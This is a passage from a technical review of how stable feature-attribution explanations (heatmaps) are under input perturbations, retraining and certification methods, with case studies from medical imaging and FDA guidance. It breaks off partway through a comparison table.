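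If half of the units are active for each image and 45% are active for both, the similarity is about 0.9. In trained networks, this ratio rose most where the explanations improved most. For standard adversarial training on MNIST, where IGR did not help, the ratio rose only from 0.40 to 0.43.

Adding IGR usually changed accuracy on unperturbed images by less than three percentage points and often raised it. The exception was on Fashion-MNIST, where adding IGR to standard adversarial training lowered accuracy from 89.8% to 81.0%. The adversarial training that IGR needs lowers accuracy more than IGR itself does. The CIFAR-10 network trained with TRADES and IGR reached 81.7%, while ordinary networks of the same type usually exceed 90%.

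### Keeping the top features on top

A lender that gives each applicant three reasons needs the top three features to stay the same, and changes further down the list matter little. Chen, Guo and colleagues, in *Training for Stable Explanation for Free*, train for this goal directly. Their 2024 method, R2ET, numbers the features from the highest gradient score $I_1$ to the lowest $I_d$ and minimises

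$$L_{\mathrm{cls}} - \lambda_1 \sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{d} (I_i - I_j) + \lambda_2 \|H\|_2$$

The first term in the training objective is the ordinary classification loss. The second rewards large gaps between the top $k$ features and the rest. The third penalises the Hessian $H$ so that the gradient changes direction more slowly. Each training step is designed to preserve the feature ranking from the previous step, so no one has to specify which features should rank highest.

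Two features keep their order in an explanation until a perturbation closes the gap between their importance scores. If the gap is 0.05 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance near the input, every perturbation with an L2 size below 0.025 preserves the order. Chen and colleagues prove in general that the safe size is the gap divided by the fastest rate at which it can close nearby. That rate is very hard to compute for a deep network, and R2ET penalises the Hessian only at the training inputs. A network trained with R2ET therefore has no certified limit unless someone computes one separately.

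The experiments covered eight datasets and used an attack on the feature ranking. For six of these datasets, the table shows the percentage of the top $k$ features that stayed in the top $k$ after the attack, with $k = 8$ for the first three and $k = 50$ for the other three.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Curvature penalty only | R2ET | R2ET without the curvature penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
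| Adult (census records) | 87.6 | 87.1 | 92.1 | 97.5 |
| Bank (marketing records) | 83.0 | 78.4 | 80.4 | 100.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.2 | 82.6 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| MNIST | 59.0 | 85.2 | 85.7 | 82.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 66.5 | 77.1 | 75.0 | 67.3 |
| ADHD (brain networks) | 45.5 | 58.2 | 71.6 | 60.7 |

For the two image datasets, the curvature penalty alone does about as well as the full method. The gaps matter most for the brain networks. For tables of personal data, the curvature penalty doesn't help, and on Bank the full method did worse than ordinary training. Chen and colleagues recommend leaving out the penalty when there are few features. On COMPAS, replacing ReLU with softplus kept 99.5% of the top features, more than any version of R2ET. The percentages for tables are also less impressive than they look, because tables have few features. COMPAS has 16 here, so two unrelated rankings would share half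 of their top eight on average.

Larger gaps seem to make attacks harder. Chen and colleagues define thickness as the gap between the top features and the rest, averaged over nearby inputs. Among COMPAS records, thickness had a correlation of 0.89 with the number of steps an attacker needed to swap the first pair, compared with only 0.06 for the size of the Hessian at the record itself. The link between thickness and the number of steps was weaker for other data, with a correlation of 0.50 on a second set of brain networks.

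R2ET takes less computation than adversarial training. It adds two backward passes for each training example, while Chen and colleagues cite adversarial methods that take 40 search steps.

The loss in performance is less clear. Chen and colleagues measure performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive case a higher score than a random negative one. They say they report only models whose AUC is close to that of the ordinary model, with a minimum of 0.74 on ADHD. Yet their appendix lists an AUC of about 0.72 for R2ET on that dataset, against 0.77 for the ordinary model. The method's largest gain in stability may therefore have come with a drop of about 0.05 in AUC.

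The gains also don't always carry over to other attribution methods. R2ET trains on simple gradients. When Chen and colleagues explained the same Adult models with integrated gradients, the overlap was 54.0% with R2ET and 71.8% with ordinary training.

### Averaging over noise to get a proof

Better training makes attacks less successful, but the failure of one attack does not show that a stronger one would fail. A certificate is a mathematical guarantee that covers every perturbation up to a stated size.

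Most certificates rely on randomized smoothing, which replaces a model's output with an average over many noisy copies of the input. Two nearby inputs produce almost the same range of noisy copies, so their averages can't differ much, even if the network's own output changes sharply between them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) proved the first tight guarantee of this kind for predictions.

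Levine, Singla and Feizi applied the idea to explanations in the same year. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2025) describes their work as the first to consider guarantees for attributions. The method adds noise to the image, simplifies each gradient map so that mainly the highest scores count, and averages the results. It then computes a minimum for the top-k overlap between the original image's averaged map and that of any perturbed image.

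The reasoning is easiest to follow if each noisy copy simply votes for its highest-scored pixels. Suppose the noise is normal with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a pixel gets a share $p$ of the votes. After a perturbation of L2 size $\|\delta\|$, its share must lie between

$$\Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) - \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big) \quad \text{and} \quad \Phi\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p) + \frac{\|\delta\|}{\sigma}\Big)$$

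where $\Phi(z)$ is again the probability that a standard normal variable is below $z$. Take $\sigma = 0.15$, a top pixel with 80% of the votes and an outsider with 50%. A perturbation of size 0.03 can lower the first share to 74% at worst and raise the second to 58% at most, so they can't change places. With a perturbation of size 0.10, the limits are 57% and 75%, and the guarantee for this pair is gone.

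### A bound on the angle between smoothed maps

In 2024, Wang and Kong aimed for a guarantee on cosine similarity instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Draw noise $\eta$ uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around zero and average the attribution $g$ over the noisy images. The smoothed attribution is $h(x) = \mathbb{E}[g(x + \eta)]$.
2. Compare the balls around the original and the perturbed image. The region they share contributes equally to both averages, so only the regions outside the overlap can make the averages differ.
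3. Bound the difference. If no map has an L2 norm above $M$, the two smoothed attributions are at most $a = M V_U / V_S$ apart, where $V_S$ is the volume of one ball and $V_U$ is the volume that lies in exactly one of the two.
4. Convert this distance into an angle. The published bound is

$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big) \ge \frac{\|h(x)\|}{\sqrt{\|h(x)\|^2 + a^2}}$$

The fourth step contains an error. The proof treats a change at right angles to $h(x)$ as the worst case, but a change that also points slightly backwards turns the map further. Take $h(x) = (1, 0)$ and $a = 0.5$. The published bound is 0.894, which is the cosine similarity after a change of (0, 0.5). A change of (−0.25, 0.433) has the same length and lowers the similarity to 0.866. The correct bound is

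$$\cos\big(h(x), h(\tilde{x})\big) \ge \sqrt{1 - \frac{a^2}{\|h(x)\|^2}} \quad \text{if } a < \|h(x)\|$$

If $a$ is at least $\|h(x)\|$, this argument gives no positive bound, because the change could cancel the map or reverse it.

For perturbations of size 0.5 to 2, the corrected bound gives no guarantee for a typical MNIST or ImageNet image. The published formula gives a value below 0.71 only when $a$ exceeds $\|h(x)\|$, and the paper's average bounds at these sizes run from 0.17 to 0.64.

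#### How small the guaranteed perturbations are

The method also has a geometric problem, because two balls in a space with many dimensions share very little volume unless their centres are extremely close. For MNIST's 784-pixel images of handwritten digits, two balls of radius 3.5 share only about 5% of their volume when a perturbation of size 0.5 separates their centres.

The corrected bound requires an overlap of more than half, since an average of maps can't be longer than the longest map. For an image with $d$ numbers, the L2 size of the perturbation therefore has to be smaller than about $1.35\,r/\sqrt{d}$. With a radius $r$ of 3.5, the limit is 0.17 for MNIST and 0.012 for a 224 × 224 colour image whose values run from 0 to 1. An attack that changes every number in such a colour image by 8 steps out of 255 has an L2 size of about 12, a thousand times the limit. For MNIST, the paper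 lists perturbations of 0.40 as safe at this radius, which is more than twice the limit.

A larger radius extends the guarantee but requires more noise. To cover a perturbation of size 0.5 on a 224 × 224 colour image, the radius would have to exceed 144. The noise would then typically change each colour value by more than a third of its range, obscuring most of the picture.

#### Sampling cost and attacks

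Nobody can calculate the average over the ball exactly, so Wang and Kong estimate it from 100,000 noisy images when they compute the bound and from 300 when they attack the smoothed maps. They report about 15 seconds for each certificate on ImageNet, but they probably timed it with far fewer samples, because 100,000 integrated gradients maps would take two million gradient computations even with only 20 gradients each.

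They also attacked each test image 20 times, and none of the 200,000 attacked images fell below the published bound. Real attacks may well do less damage than the theory allows, but this test can't fix the proof.

### Certificates for single pixels

A minimum similarity for the whole map doesn't tell a doctor which highlighted areas are safe to rely on. Anani and colleagues certify each pixel separately, and their method works with any attribution method:

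1. Choose a percentage $K$. In each map, mark the top $K$% of pixels as important and the others as unimportant.
2. Add normal noise to the image 100 times, with a standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.15$, and compute a marked map for each noisy copy.
3. Certify a pixel as important or unimportant if its probability of getting that mark exceeds a threshold $q$, here 0.75. Otherwise, abstain.

The certificate holds for every perturbation with an L2 size below

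$$R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(q)$$

With these settings, $R$ is 0.10. The formula follows from the limits on vote shares. A perturbation of size $R$ can lower a share of 75% to 50% but no further, so the majority can't change. If someone repeated the whole procedure on the perturbed image, it might abstain on a pixel it had certified as important, but it should not certify that pixel as unimportant.

The procedure estimates each probability from 100 copies, so a pixel could get 76 votes by luck. For 99.9% confidence that the true share is above 75%, a pixel needs about 89 votes, and more when thousands of pixels are tested at once.

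#### What a radius of 0.10 covers

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* illustrates the scale with a change of L2 size 1.0, which could alter 1,000 pixels by 8 steps out of 255 each. At a size of 0.10, an attacker could change about 650 of the 150,528 numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by one step each. Rounding calculated values to whole steps, as software does when it saves a resized image, typically changes the image by about 0.44. The certificate therefore covers only changes smaller than those from ordinary image processing, and the standard limit of 8 steps for every number is far outside its range.

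Increasing the noise extends the radius proportionally, but fewer pixels then qualify. Increasing $q$ also extends the radius but makes each certificate harder to get.

#### Which methods earn certificates

Anani and colleagues tested 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet networks. Because sampling takes a lot of computation, they used only 100 images, all of which two of the networks had classified with high confidence. The methods could do worse on less clear-cut images, for which a doctor might most want an explanation.

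For pixel-level maps on ResNet-18, integrated gradients and most other gradient-based methods had almost no certified pixels. LRP did much better, and RISE did best. RISE repeatedly covers random parts of the image and credits the parts that tend to be visible when the class score is high. Methods such as Grad-CAM received more certificates at the network's last convolutional layer, where each cell covers a large area and small shifts disappear.

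A high share of certified pixels can be misleading. At $K = 5$, 95% of the pixels in every map are unimportant by definition, so a method can certify most of the picture without certifying any important pixels. Simple gradients from the last layer of ResNet-18 had among the highest shares because they produced nearly the same grid for every input. Anani and colleagues therefore also check whether the certified pixels fall on the right object, and on that test these gradients did no better than chance.

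### Another meaning of "stability"

In some recent guarantees, "stability" means a different property. Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, treat an explanation as a set of selected features. They mask all the other features and test whether the model's prediction stays the same when they reveal a few of them. In one example, a network recognises a loggerhead sea turtle from only the parts of a photograph that LIME selects, but predicts a coral reef when given three more parts.

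An explanation is hard-stable at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ features changes the prediction. Soft stability asks for the share of such additions that leave it unchanged. To estimate this stability rate, Jin and colleagues draw additions at random and count how often the prediction holds. To get within $e$ of the true rate, with a probability of failure of at most $\gamma$, they need

$$N \ge \frac{\ln(2/\gamma)}{2e^2}$$

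samples. For an error of 0.05 and 99% confidence, that is 1,060 samples, however many features the input has.

If all the sampled additions preserve the prediction, Jin and colleagues call the result a certificate of hard stability, but additions outside the sample could still change the prediction. After 459 successes without a failure, a tester can be 99% confident that at most 1% of all the possible additions would do so. If an image has 196 patches and the explanation selects 20, there are 908,777 ways to add up to three patches, including adding none, so about 9,000 of them could still change the prediction.

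An earlier method does cover every addition up to its limit. *Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing* (2023) averages the model's predictions over randomly masked inputs, which limits how strongly a few features can affect the result. It reports strong guarantees with a small loss of accuracy. Jin and colleagues describe the guarantees as conservative and the trade-off with accuracy as severe. They also point out that the guarantees apply only to the averaged model, while their own sampling works on the original model.

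Neither method tests whether an explanation changes when the input does. In the model with two blood markers, marker A alone gives a positive result at (1.01, 1.00), and revealing marker B doesn't change that. The explanation "A" is therefore perfectly stable by Jin and colleagues' definition, and so is "B". Yet a tiny change in the markers flips the gradient explanation from one to the other. An auditor who reads that an explanation has a stability guarantee has to check whether the guarantee covers the explanation or the prediction.

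### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate for the smoothed map does not cover the ordinary one. If a supplier certifies the average of maps from 100 noisy copies of an input, but the product displays a single integrated gradients map to save time, an attacker can still change the map the doctor sees. For the guarantee to apply, the product has to display the smoothed map, which takes about 100 times as much computation.

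The guarantee also covers only changes up to the stated size in the stated norm, which excludes even a slight rotation. A rotation that changes only 1% of the numbers in a 224 × 224 colour image by half their range has an L2 size of about 19, nearly 200 times the radius of 0.10. Anyone who needs protection against rotations has to test them separately or find a proof designed for them.

Each certificate covers one input and one version of the model, so every new patient's scan needs its own. A supplier who fine-tunes the network also has to repeat the calculation, because the old vote shares came from the earlier version. A dishonest supplier could certify one network and install another, so an auditor should record a checksum of the certified model's weights and compare it with that of the installed model.

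## Tests on medical images and in other safety-critical uses

When a hospital lowers an X-ray dose or rotates an image by a few degrees, the image changes far more than certificates cover, so the effect on heatmaps has to be tested. Researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, have proposed a way to do this and tried it on mammograms, which are X-ray images of the breast.

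### Four criteria in a fixed order

Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explainability*, judge an explanation by four criteria:

1. Consistency is the framework's name for explanation robustness.
2. Plausibility means that the explanation agrees with medical knowledge. A heatmap for a breast lesion should highlight the place where a radiologist has marked the lesion.
3. Fidelity, or faithfulness, means that the explanation matches how the model reached its output. A tester can remove the highlighted area and check whether the output changes.
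4. Usefulness means that the explanation helps doctors do a task better or faster.

Developers can test the first three on images they already have, while usefulness requires a study with medical professionals. Testing consistency first keeps erratic explanations out of these expensive studies. Bad information on the screen can do harm, as in a pilot experiment cited by Lago and colleagues, where people reading chest X-rays did worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks. *Artificial intelligence for perioperative precision in surgical oncology* also recommends testing explanations for fidelity, stability and usefulness instead of assuming they create trust.

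The developer records the results on a scorecard, together with the attribution method, its software version, the intended users and known failures. The framework sets no pass thresholds, so the developer has to choose and justify one for each use.

Testing plausibility before fidelity does not suit every audit. A heatmap that accurately showed the pneumonia network's use of the word PORTABLE would have low plausibility, so the tester might discard it before checking its fidelity. An auditor looking for such shortcuts needs that heatmap. Lago and colleagues give a similar example, in which a classifier relies on patient information in the background. They advise testing plausibility and fidelity independently, which is hard to reconcile with using plausibility as a filter.

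### The test on synthetic mammograms

The case study used 150 computer-generated mammograms, half of which contained one lesion. The network, a Faster R-CNN, draws boxes around suspected lesions. It had been trained on images of fatty breasts with 7 mm-radius lesions, and on that breast type it separated images with and without lesions perfectly. Lago and colleagues made the test harder by reducing the lesion radius to 5 mm.

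They compared two methods related to Grad-CAM. Ablation CAM removes parts of the network and measures how much each removal changes the output. Eigen CAM finds the main pattern in the feature maps, without measuring its effect on the output.

The researchers varied the radiation dose and rotated the images. Lower doses make an X-ray grainier because fewer photons reach the detector. Halving the dose raises the noise relative to the signal by about 41%. The researchers compared the heatmaps by intersection over union, structural similarity and mean squared error, which is the squared L2 distance divided by the number of pixels. All three scores fluctuated noticeably, although the network's accuracy remained stable. The scores appear only in plots, not in the paper's text.

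Accuracy can stay the same even when predictions for individual images change. If ten predictions changed from right to wrong and ten from wrong to right, accuracy would be the same, but 20 heatmaps would explain new predictions. A strict robustness test excludes such images, and Lago and colleagues do not say whether they did this.

The rotations are also hard to interpret. The paper's example rotates the image by 50 degrees, far more than a slight movement by the patient would. Mammography includes a second view from roughly 45 degrees, but that view changes which tissues overlap instead of rotating the same picture. The researchers rotated the example's heatmap back to its original position, but they do not state whether they also did this before computing the scores.

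The dose test is closer to hospital practice. Synthetic images are useful here because exposing real patients to several doses just to compare heatmaps would be unethical. Software can also generate the same breast with and without a lesion, so the researchers know exactly where the lesion is. But real mammograms vary in ways that the software may not reproduce, and the test covers only one network. The case study suggests that such a test is practical, but it is weaker evidence of how stable heatmaps are in a clinic.

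Ablation CAM also did better than Eigen CAM on plausibility and fidelity. Lago and colleagues did not test usefulness.

### What the FDA asks of explanations

The framework is the researchers' own work and, according to its disclaimer, does not represent FDA policy. The agency's draft recommendations for companies are in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (January 2025). In an appendix on transparency, the agency warns that explainability tools "could also significantly mislead users" if developers do not design and validate them well. It recommends validation "through appropriate testing" but does not specify which tests.

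Two other recommendations concern what the company tells users and reviewers. The labelling should explain any visualisations that add context to the model's output. The application should describe features that users can configure, such as heatmaps, and how these could affect decisions.

Another appendix discusses precision studies, in which testers measure the same patient several times. Repeatability is the agreement between measurements under the same conditions, and reproducibility is the agreement under different conditions, such as another operator or device. The FDA applies these ideas to the device's output and does not mention explanations. A company that runs such a study could compute a heatmap for each measurement with little extra work. The heatmaps would then come from inputs that differ by realistic amounts. The agency notes that repeated measurement is not always feasible,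 for instance when it could harm the patient.

FDA guidance is not binding. When it says "should", the agency is recommending something, not requiring it. Elangovan and Ting therefore overstate its force when they write that FDA guidance "requires explainability proportional to clinical risk". The document they cite for this, on planned changes to AI devices, is also guidance.

The 2025 document was still a draft in October 2026. Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that the FDA had made finishing it a top priority for the 2027 fiscal year. An earlier agenda had put it on a second-tier list. Even the final version would let a company market a heatmap without a consistency test, unless a reviewer asked for one.

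### How many products show an explanation

Many medical AI products have no explanation to test. *The clinician-AI interface* (McNamara, Yi and Lotter, 2024) examined 140 FDA clearances from January 2016 to October 2023, covering 104 products that use deep learning to help interpret medical images. Of these products, 59% only perform triage, moving suspicious cases up the queue without marking anything on the image. The triage products offer no explanations, so at most about 43 of the 104 products offer any. Elangovan and Ting attribute a figure of 37% to this study, which fits that limit but does not appear in the article's text.

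Most products that offer some explanation show a location, for example with a box or a heatmap. Five describe findings in words, such as "round", five give measurements, and one retrieves similar training images. McNamara and colleagues found no product that offered counterfactual explanations.

The 41% includes products that offer anything to help a doctor understand the prediction, not only attributions. A box around a lesion, for example, is often just the output of a product designed to find lesions. The share of products with attribution heatmaps is therefore probably much lower.

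Whether a consistency test like the one on mammograms is relevant also depends on the disease. It would be relevant to some of the 14 products for breast cancer, which included several types that mark lesions, but to none of the 14 products for bleeding inside the skull, which were all triage software.

### Earlier tests on chest X-rays

Elangovan and Ting summarise two studies that found problems with chest X-ray heatmaps before the FDA researchers published their framework. One, by Arun and colleagues (2021), examined how similar heatmaps remain when the same kind of network is trained again (repeatability) and how similar they are between different kinds of network (reproducibility). XRAI, a method that scores whole regions instead of single pixels, was the most repeatable on InceptionV3 networks but not on DenseNet-121. Reproducibility was consistently low.

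Two kinds of network may use different evidence, so low agreement between their heatmaps does not show that the heatmap method is faulty. Repeatability is the more practical concern for a hospital. If a supplier retrains its network every year and the maps change each time, doctors can't rely on what they have learned about reading them.

Saporta and colleagues (2022) compared how well heatmaps and radiologists located findings. All seven heatmap methods, including Grad-CAM, did significantly worse than the radiologists, and the gap varied between conditions. In the FDA researchers' terms, this comparison tests plausibility. A heatmap can miss a diseased area because the attribution method is poor or because the network relied on something else, and a comparison with radiologists does not show which.

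### A ranking that depends on the heatmap method

Elangovan and Ting tested how fine-tuning, rather than perturbing the input, changes the heatmaps of three networks that sort chest X-rays into five classes. They saved each network twice, first when only its final layer had learned from the X-rays and again after fine-tuning all layers, when every network had an AUC above 99%. For each network, they compared the heatmaps from the two saved versions on 2,430 test images that all three networks had classified correctly at both points. They measured overlap as the intersection over union of the areas that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1.

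The results for each class are less clear-cut than the overall reversal between InceptionV3 and DenseNet201:

| Class | LayerCAM, InceptionV3 | LayerCAM, DenseNet201 | Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 | Grad-CAM++, DenseNet201 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.806 | 0.833 | 0.622 | 0.816 |
| Pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.711 | 0.606 | 0.677 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 | 0.617 | 0.688 | 0.615 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 | 0.825 | 0.404 | 0.818 |
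| Lung opacity | 0.767 | 0.695 | 0.725 | 0.691 |
| Published weighted average | 0.777 | 0.699 | 0.643 | 0.690 |
| Average with equal weights | 0.768 | 0.736 | 0.609 | 0.723 |

The more stable network changes with the explanation method only for pneumonia. With both LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++, InceptionV3 is more stable for tuberculosis and lung opacity, and DenseNet201 is more stable for normal lungs and COVID-19. The overall order reverses mainly because the differences between the networks change in size. For COVID-19, InceptionV3's overlap falls from 0.720 with LayerCAM to 0.404 with Grad-CAM++.

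The third network, ResNet50V2, had the lowest overlap in every class with both methods, averaging 0.519 and 0.383. Stability therefore depends partly on the network, although the paper's title includes the phrase "Not the Model" and attributes stability to the combination of model and method.

#### Weights and measures

The published averages also depend heavily on tuberculosis, which makes up 141 of the 3,354 test images but counts for 53% of the result. Elangovan and Ting average the overlap within each class, which is enough to stop large classes from dominating, but they then give rare classes extra weight. When all classes are weighted equally, InceptionV3's lead under LayerCAM shrinks from 0.078 to 0.032, while DenseNet201's lead under Grad-CAM++ grows from 0.047 to 0.114. In the paper's statistical appendix, the LayerCAM difference is only 0.019, which Elangovan and Ting classify as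 negligible. A fairer summary is that the two networks are about equally stable with LayerCAM and that DenseNet201 is clearly more stable with Grad-CAM++.

The ranking changes again when stability is measured by Pearson's correlation. ResNet50V2 then had the most stable maps with both methods (0.403 and 0.506), while InceptionV3's LayerCAM maps, which had the highest overlap, had the lowest correlation (0.220).

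Large highlighted areas could explain this. If two unrelated maps each highlight 80% of an image, their intersection over union is 0.67 on average. The paper doesn't report a chance level, so how much of InceptionV3's 0.777 reflects real agreement is unclear. For images of 224 × 224 pixels, the InceptionV3 layer also has a coarser grid than the other two (5 × 5 cells against 7 × 7), which makes the overlaps harder to compare.

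LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are similar, since both use gradients to weight feature maps in the same layer. Elangovan and Ting acknowledge that they have not yet tested methods such as SHAP and integrated gradients, or networks other than convolutional ones. The paper also describes only one training run for each network, so another run might give a different ranking.

### Whether testing one method is enough

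Elangovan and Ting reply to the objection that a developer can choose the most suitable attribution method and test only that one. They answer that there are no agreed criteria for choosing. They also imagine a hospital that approves InceptionV3 because its LayerCAM maps are stable, then displays Grad-CAM++ maps to save computation. The predictions would stay the same, so ordinary monitoring would not detect the loss of stability.

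This example supports keeping a product to one explanation method more than it supports testing several. If a product only ever displays LayerCAM maps, the stability of its Grad-CAM++ maps does not affect the doctor. Elangovan and Ting accept results from a single method if the developer limits the claim to that method. They also want regulators to require new validation whenever a supplier changes the method, which would solve the problem in their example.

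Elangovan and Ting argue that changes in heatmaps matter even when predictions remain accurate, because doctors lose trust when the highlighted anatomy changes for the same disease. They add that corrected mistakes cannot explain the changes, because they counted only images that the networks had classified correctly both times.

However, fine-tuning improved the networks overall. InceptionV3's F1 score, which combines the share of cases found with the share of positive results that are correct, rose from 0.767 to 0.965. Its heatmaps may have changed because it learned to use better evidence. Comparing the maps with radiologists' markings could help settle this. Elangovan and Ting agree that their measures assess consistency rather than clinical correctness. A perturbation test avoids this problem because it changes the input and leaves the network unchanged.

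Elangovan and Ting partly accept the objection that attribution methods measure different things, so their results should be expected to differ. They argue that this is why a result from one method cannot support a general claim about stability. They also object to combining the methods into one score, because a hospital would still not know which result to act on.

Yet the paper proposes its own combined score for benchmarks, which subtracts the variance between methods from the average stability. With equal weights, the published averages give InceptionV3 0.706 and DenseNet201 0.694. The paper instead lists 0.675 for InceptionV3 and 0.736 for DenseNet201, and recommends DenseNet201. The variance is so small (0.0045 for InceptionV3) that subtracting it hardly lowers the score of a network whose stability depends on the method. Reporting the result for each method separately would be clearer.

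### Disagreement between attribution methods

Two methods can give different explanations even if each is stable. Integrated gradients and Shapley values divide the credit for $\min(x_1, x_2)$ differently at (1, 3), but small changes to the input barely affect either result. Both methods would pass a robustness test, but a user who saw both explanations would not know which to follow.

According to Elangovan and Ting, Krishna and colleagues (2024) found that 84% of practitioners had encountered conflicting explanations of the same prediction. This figure does not measure how often explanations conflict. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients frequently contradicted one another on four real-world datasets. Practitioners had no standard way to resolve conflicts and relied on their own rules of thumb.

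Larger comparisons have not shown any one attribution method to be clearly best. Elangovan and Ting cite Duan and colleagues (2024), who found that the ranking of eight methods varied considerably with the network, the dataset and the evaluation method. They also cite Klein and colleagues (2024), who tested 17 methods with 20 measures in 7,560 combinations and found that conflicting measures made the rankings unreliable. Han and colleagues (2022) showed theoretically that no single method can approximate every model's behaviour faithfully.

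Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, especially when the methods are closely related, as LayerCAM and Grad-CAM++ are. An auditor can use disagreement to decide which cases to examine more closely. If one heatmap highlights a lung and another highlights a label in the corner of the X-ray, the auditor can cover each area in turn to see which affects the prediction more. This check can mislead, because a network may react unpredictably to an X-ray with a covered patch.

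### Applying the test to driving and machinery

The same three steps can test explanations in driving, aviation and industrial monitoring, but the tester has to choose different neighbours. Suppose an automated car fails to brake for a pedestrian, and an investigator uses a heatmap to find out what the car's network responded to. The investigator depends on a single explanation, as does the doctor choosing a biopsy site.

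Consecutive frames of the video are realistic examples of similar inputs. At 50 km/h and 30 frames per second, the car moves about 0.46 m between frames. A pedestrian 20 m ahead who appears 100 pixels tall in one frame is about 102 pixels tall in the next. The investigator can match the pedestrian's outline in the two frames and then compare the heatmaps. If the network's output is almost the same but the highlighted area moves from the pedestrian to a shadow, neither map is a safe basis for explaining the failure.

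Sensor data have a similar alignment problem. A model might detect faults in an aircraft engine or a pump from vibration measured 10,000 times a second. A recording that starts one millisecond later contains nearly the same signal, shifted by ten positions. If the attributions score each measurement, the two recordings' attributions could lose most of their top-k overlap even if they mark the same vibrations. Before comparing them, the tester should shift one by ten positions to align them, or add up the scores for each sensor.

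The right level of detail depends on what the technician does with the explanation. If the technician only uses it to choose which of three bearings to inspect, the test should check whether the same bearing still ranks first. Recordings taken a few seconds apart under the same load are good inputs to compare, because the bearings hardly wear in that time.

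## Explanations that are stable but wrong

Suppose a program draws the same heatmap over every chest X-ray. The heatmap would contain no information about the patient or the network, but it would pass every robustness test, with a top-k overlap of 1, a maximum sensitivity of 0, and a certificate that holds for perturbations of any size. Yeh and colleagues point out that a constant explanation always gets the best possible score on their sensitivity measure.

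An explanation map can vary from image to image and still contain no information about the network. An edge detector, a standard tool that marks sharp changes in brightness, produces nearly the same drawing for two nearly identical photographs. The drawing looks like a plausible explanation because it outlines the object, but it doesn't depend on the network at all.

### Scrambling the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested whether real saliency methods have the same defect. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, one layer at a time from output to input, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomizing the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that explains the trained network ought to change.

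Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative values to zero whenever the gradient passes back through a ReLU unit, gave almost the same map however many layers the researchers scrambled. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies that map by a Grad-CAM heatmap, did too. Simple gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test because their maps changed.

In another test, the researchers shuffled the training labels and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. The network could only guess on new images. Simple gradients, SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM gave clearly different maps for this network and one trained on the true labels. Guided Backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of each handwritten digit, and a person looking only at that map might have accepted it.

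Adebayo and colleagues trace the outlines to the structure of convolutional networks. In a network with one convolutional layer, the gradient at a pixel depends on which of the ReLU units around it are active. All pixels in a uniform area have the same pattern of active units and so the same gradient, while the pattern differs at an edge. The gradient can therefore show an outline even when the weights are random. They only suggest that something similar happens in deeper networks.

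#### Why the sign matters

Integrated gradients and gradient × input had mixed results. The shape of a bird remained visible after the researchers had scrambled many layers. The rank correlation stayed high when they ignored the signs of the scores, but fell to about zero almost immediately when they included the signs.

Multiplying by the input explains much of this. Suppose 20% of the pixels in a picture of a digit are white ink and the rest are black, with a value of zero. Gradient × input gives every black pixel a score of zero, whatever the network computes. Even if two networks had completely unrelated gradients, their scores would have a rank correlation of about 0.98 when signs are ignored, because the same black pixels score zero in both. The correlation would be about 0 when signs are kept.

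Yeh and colleagues found a similar gap after scrambling only the last layer of a ResNet-50. When the signs of the scores were ignored, the correlation between the maps before and after scrambling was 0.57 for simple gradients and 0.62 for SmoothGrad, but it fell to 0.17 and 0.10 when the signs were kept. Many products show only the size of the scores, so an auditor should run the test on the map that the product displays.

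#### What later work made of the tests

*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that leaves the gradients unmodified, including DeepLIFT, gives a different explanation when the network's weights are scrambled. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) proposed modified versions of gradient × input and LRP. After scrambling, the original methods still showed the digit or bird in the image, while the modified versions removed much of its structure.

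Researchers still use the randomisation test, but sometimes conclude too much from it. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) reports that scrambling its image model's weights changes the maps considerably, and suggests on this basis that the highlighted regions "are indeed what the model sees". The result shows only that the maps depend on the weights. A program could use a checksum of the weights to generate a fixed pattern of random dots that explains nothing. The pattern would pass the robustness test because it would be the same for every patient, and the randomisation test because it would change completely when the weights were scrambled.

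### Whether stability costs faithfulness

Ruling out such patterns requires a test of faithfulness. Yeh and colleagues measure infidelity, the average squared error of the explanation's predictions:

$$\mathrm{INFD} = \mathbb{E}_I\Big[\big(I \cdot \phi(x) - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Here $I$ is a large change to the input, such as blanking out a patch of the image. The product $I \cdot \phi(x)$ is the drop in the class score that the attribution predicts, and the square brackets contain the actual drop. Lower values are better.

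Other researchers compare the explanation with the gradient itself. *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations* (Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues, 2024) calls this gradient matching. Under this definition, the plain gradient is perfect, so smoothing can't improve it.

The model that scores a patient by the higher of two blood markers shows how much this choice matters. In the table, the infidelity test sets marker A, marker B or both to zero, with equal probability. The stability column gives the L2 change in the explanation between two nearly identical inputs, (1.01, 1.00) and (1.00, 1.01).

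| Explanation | Change between the two tests | Distance from gradient at (1.01, 1.00) | Infidelity at (1.01, 1.00) | Infidelity at (1.01, 0.20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.41 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.01 |
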